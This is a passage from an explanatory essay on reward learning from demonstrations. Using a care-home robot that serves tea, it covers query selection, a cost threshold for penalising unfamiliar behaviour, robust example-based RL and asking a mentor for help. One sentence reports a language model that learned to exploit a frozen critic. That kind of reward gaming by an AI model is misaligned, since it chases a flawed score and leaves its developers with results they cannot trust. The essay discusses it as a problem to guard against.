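The most direct way to find out whether B is acceptable is to show somebody a B rollout and ask. If all the tables are alike, one answer distinguishes the two care homes. Choosing rollouts at random works well enough for B, since nearly one in three would show it. For a behavior that makes up 1% of the rollouts, a reviewer would have to watch 100 on average to see one. Choosing behavior that is common in the rollouts but rare or absent in the demonstrations is more efficient.

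A standard alternative is to ask people about the cases where the learner is least certain. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for actions after each episode. This could miss B, because a discriminator trained on these demonstrations gives B a score of zero, the same as C, and so would appear certain that B is not expert behavior. Its least certain cases might be slightly unusual ways of handing over the cup.

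Engineers may also have to keep asking for labels as the policy changes. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) presents a method for language models that keeps the average share of prompts with true labels within a fixed limit. In each round of training, the method obtains true labels for some prompts and estimates the rest by combining the model's own answers.

Asking for more demonstrations may not settle whether behavior no one demonstrates is acceptable. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method for selecting the demonstrations most informative about the reward, and proves bounds on how many a learner needs for a good policy. But a carer with a fixed habit of handing over a cup would respond to most requests by doing the same again.

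In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) instead have the robot ask about features that a person's earlier teaching left unresolved. The robot asks the person to compare options and explains which features to consider. In simulation, choosing questions this way beat a standard method by up to 30.8% when few questions were asked. In a user study, the choice of questions and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and they worked better together.

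In the care home, a resident who prefers to be handed the cup may still find it perfectly acceptable for the robot to leave it on the table. If the robot asks only which option is better, and not whether each is acceptable, the answer will add to the existing bias toward handing over the cup (A).

### Whether to punish the unfamiliar

Engineers can't ask about every behavior, so they have to guess the reward for some of them. One reason to guess pessimistically is that reinforcement learning searches for high rewards, including mistaken ones, as when a language model learned to exploit a frozen critic. Even if 90% of undemonstrated behaviors are acceptable, a policy may settle on one of the others because its reward is too high. The behavior that training selects may therefore be less likely to be acceptable than the average undemonstrated behavior.

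Some mistakes are irreversible. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most learning theory assumes a learner can recover from any error, so it can try everything and keep what works. They instead score a learner by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, so good behavior later can't compensate for a catastrophe. If each step carries a 0.1% risk, the risk of at least one catastrophe over 1,000 steps is about 63%.

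But avoiding everything unfamiliar also causes problems. A robot that can only hand over the cup cannot serve a resident whose hands are full of knitting. If many organizations train on similar demonstrations, their robots or language models will all lack the same alternatives. The penalty would also affect some people more than others. A resident with a tremor may always want tea on the table, and if none of the filmed residents had a tremor, the robot would be penalized for the service this person needs.

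*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates both concerns with its "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and, as with the two care homes, the learner can't tell which is which without outside information. Avoiding an untried action could therefore mean missing the high reward, and trying it could mean being stuck with the low one.

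### A rule for weighing the two mistakes

Let u be the probability that a behavior is unacceptable. Let L be the cost of wrongly penalizing acceptable behavior and H the cost of wrongly permitting unacceptable behavior. Penalizing is a mistake with probability 1 − u, so its expected cost is (1 − u)L. Permitting has an expected cost of uH. Penalizing is better if

uH > (1 − u)L,

which rearranges to

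u > L/(L + H).

Suppose u is 0.1 and L is 1. If wrongly permitting the behavior could scald someone and H is 100, the threshold is 1/101, or about 0.01. The expected loss is 0.9 for penalizing and 10 for permitting, so the engineer should penalize. If the worst outcome is a wet tablecloth and H is 5, the threshold is 1/6, or about 0.17. The expected loss is still 0.9 for penalizing but only 0.5 for permitting, so the engineer should permit.

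The two-worlds proof shows that the demonstrations and rollouts alone can't determine u, but a rough range is often enough. If u is between 0.05 and 0.4, the engineer should penalize the behavior when H is 100 and permit it when H is 1, which puts the threshold at 0.5. The exact value of u matters only when the threshold falls inside the range, as it does when H is 5.

The engineer can also use the rule to work out how many human judgments a behavior needs. Suppose the engineer initially considers every possible fraction of acceptable B deliveries equally likely. If reviewers watch n randomly chosen B deliveries and approve them all, the probability that the next one is unacceptable is 1/(n + 2). This falls to the threshold when n reaches H/L − 1. If L is 1, the engineer needs four approvals in a row when H is 5, and 99 when H is 100.

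Asking is worthwhile if the loss from asking is smaller than the expected loss from the better of the two guesses. When u is 0.1 and an answer would be certain to be correct, the engineer should accept a loss of up to 0.9 to get it if H is 100, and up to 0.5 if H is 5. If the answer applies to the next 1,000 deliveries, it is worth 1,000 times as much. A question about a common behavior can therefore be worth a lot of a reviewer's time.

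### Penalizing or giving no credit

An engineer who decides against permitting B, leaving the tea on the table, can give it a negative reward or none. Suppose handing over the cup earns 1, a known failure earns −1 and taking the tea away earns 0. When the resident's hands are full, a robot that gets −1 for B will take the tea away. If B earns 0, the two options earn the same, so the robot may still leave the tea on the table. Neither reward gives the robot a reason to choose B when it could hand over the cup.

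Giving B no credit differs from penalizing it only if the engineer can recognize some failures. Without labeled failures, the engineer knows only that B and C are both absent from the demonstrations. A robot that got a reward of 0 for both would use the narrow chair arm as readily as the table.

Many engineers decide how to reward undemonstrated behavior without noticing, when they choose a reward formula. With the best discriminator, such behavior earns 0 under −log(1 − D) but the lowest possible reward under log D. Even a reward of 0 discourages a behavior if all the other steps earn more.

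### Planning for the worst selection

A more cautious engineer might choose the rule with the best worst case, without estimating u. The worst case is a loss of H if B is permitted and a loss of L if B is penalized, so the engineer would penalize B whenever H is greater than L. When H is 5 and L is 1, the engineer would penalize B even with good evidence that u is only 0.1.

Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, apply worst-case reasoning to how the examples were selected. A user supplies examples of a completed task, such as an open drawer, and the policy learns to reach similar situations. They point out that these examples can't show how likely each situation is to count as success, because they also depend on how often the user visited it. A person might usually put things away at eye level, while a robot more often reaches the bottom shelf.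 If the learner assumes that the person visits each shelf as often as the robot does, it will conclude that higher shelves are better.

To avoid this, the robust version of their method assumes the worst about the user's visits. For each situation x, let d(x) be its share of the examples, v(x) its share of the user's visits and m(x) its share of the policy's time. If k is the user's overall success rate, the probability that x counts as success is k d(x)/v(x). An imagined adversary chooses v to make the policy's expected success,

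k × sum of m(x)d(x)/v(x),

as low as possible. Since the values of v must add up to 1, the adversary's best choice is to make v(x) proportional to √(m(x)d(x)). The policy's expected success is then

k × (sum of √(m(x)d(x)))².

The policy that maximizes this also minimizes the squared Hellinger distance, the sum of (√m(x) − √d(x))². The robust method therefore trains the policy to match the distribution of the examples as closely as possible, much as GAIL does with a different distance.

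With the earlier demonstrations, 95% A and 5% B, a policy that did both in those proportions would score k, the maximum. One that always did A would score 0.95k, and one that did A and B equally often would score 0.72k. When every demonstration shows A, the score is k times the policy's share of A, so time spent on B adds nothing, just like time spent on C. The method guards against wrong frequencies among demonstrated successes, because the adversary can change how often the user visited a situation, but a situation that never appears among the examples cannot count as success.

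The derivation also lets the adversary choose some impossible values of v. If the policy always does A, the adversary sets the user's visits to B to zero, although 5% of the examples show B. The formula for B's probability of success then divides by zero.

The method can still preserve variety that the examples contain. In a small navigation task with two groups of success examples, one closer than the other, the ordinary method went straight to the closer group. When Eysenbach and colleagues repeatedly collected new data from the current policy, the policy visited both groups, which is roughly what the robust objective favors. They prove that, under strong assumptions, this repeated training would not change a policy that already solves the robust problem. They call this result quite weak because it requires a policy that spends all its time in successful situations and doesn't show that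 training would find that policy.

### Stopping to ask

The robot could also stop and ask before doing something unfamiliar. In the 2024 model by Plaut and colleagues, a learner can ask a mentor at any step what the mentor would do. They assume that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Despite this assumption, in the worst case, any learner whose rate of questions falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

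The result improves if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The learner can then become almost as safe as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. In a 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend this from avoiding catastrophe to earning high reward where some actions are irreversible and the learner may never see the same situation twice.

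These guarantees describe the very long run. In the 2025 result, the bound on the average shortfall per step shrinks as T^(−1/(2n + 2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. With ten dimensions, halving the bound takes about four million times as many steps. A real robot might learn much faster than this worst case, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it will.

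The guarantees also compare the learner with the mentor, who answers by showing an action. If the robot asks a carer what to do for a resident who is knitting, the carer may set the cup on the table, which would show that doing so is acceptable at least then. At most other times the carer would hand over the cup, and the robot would learn nothing about whether the table is acceptable. It would have to ask whether it may use the table.
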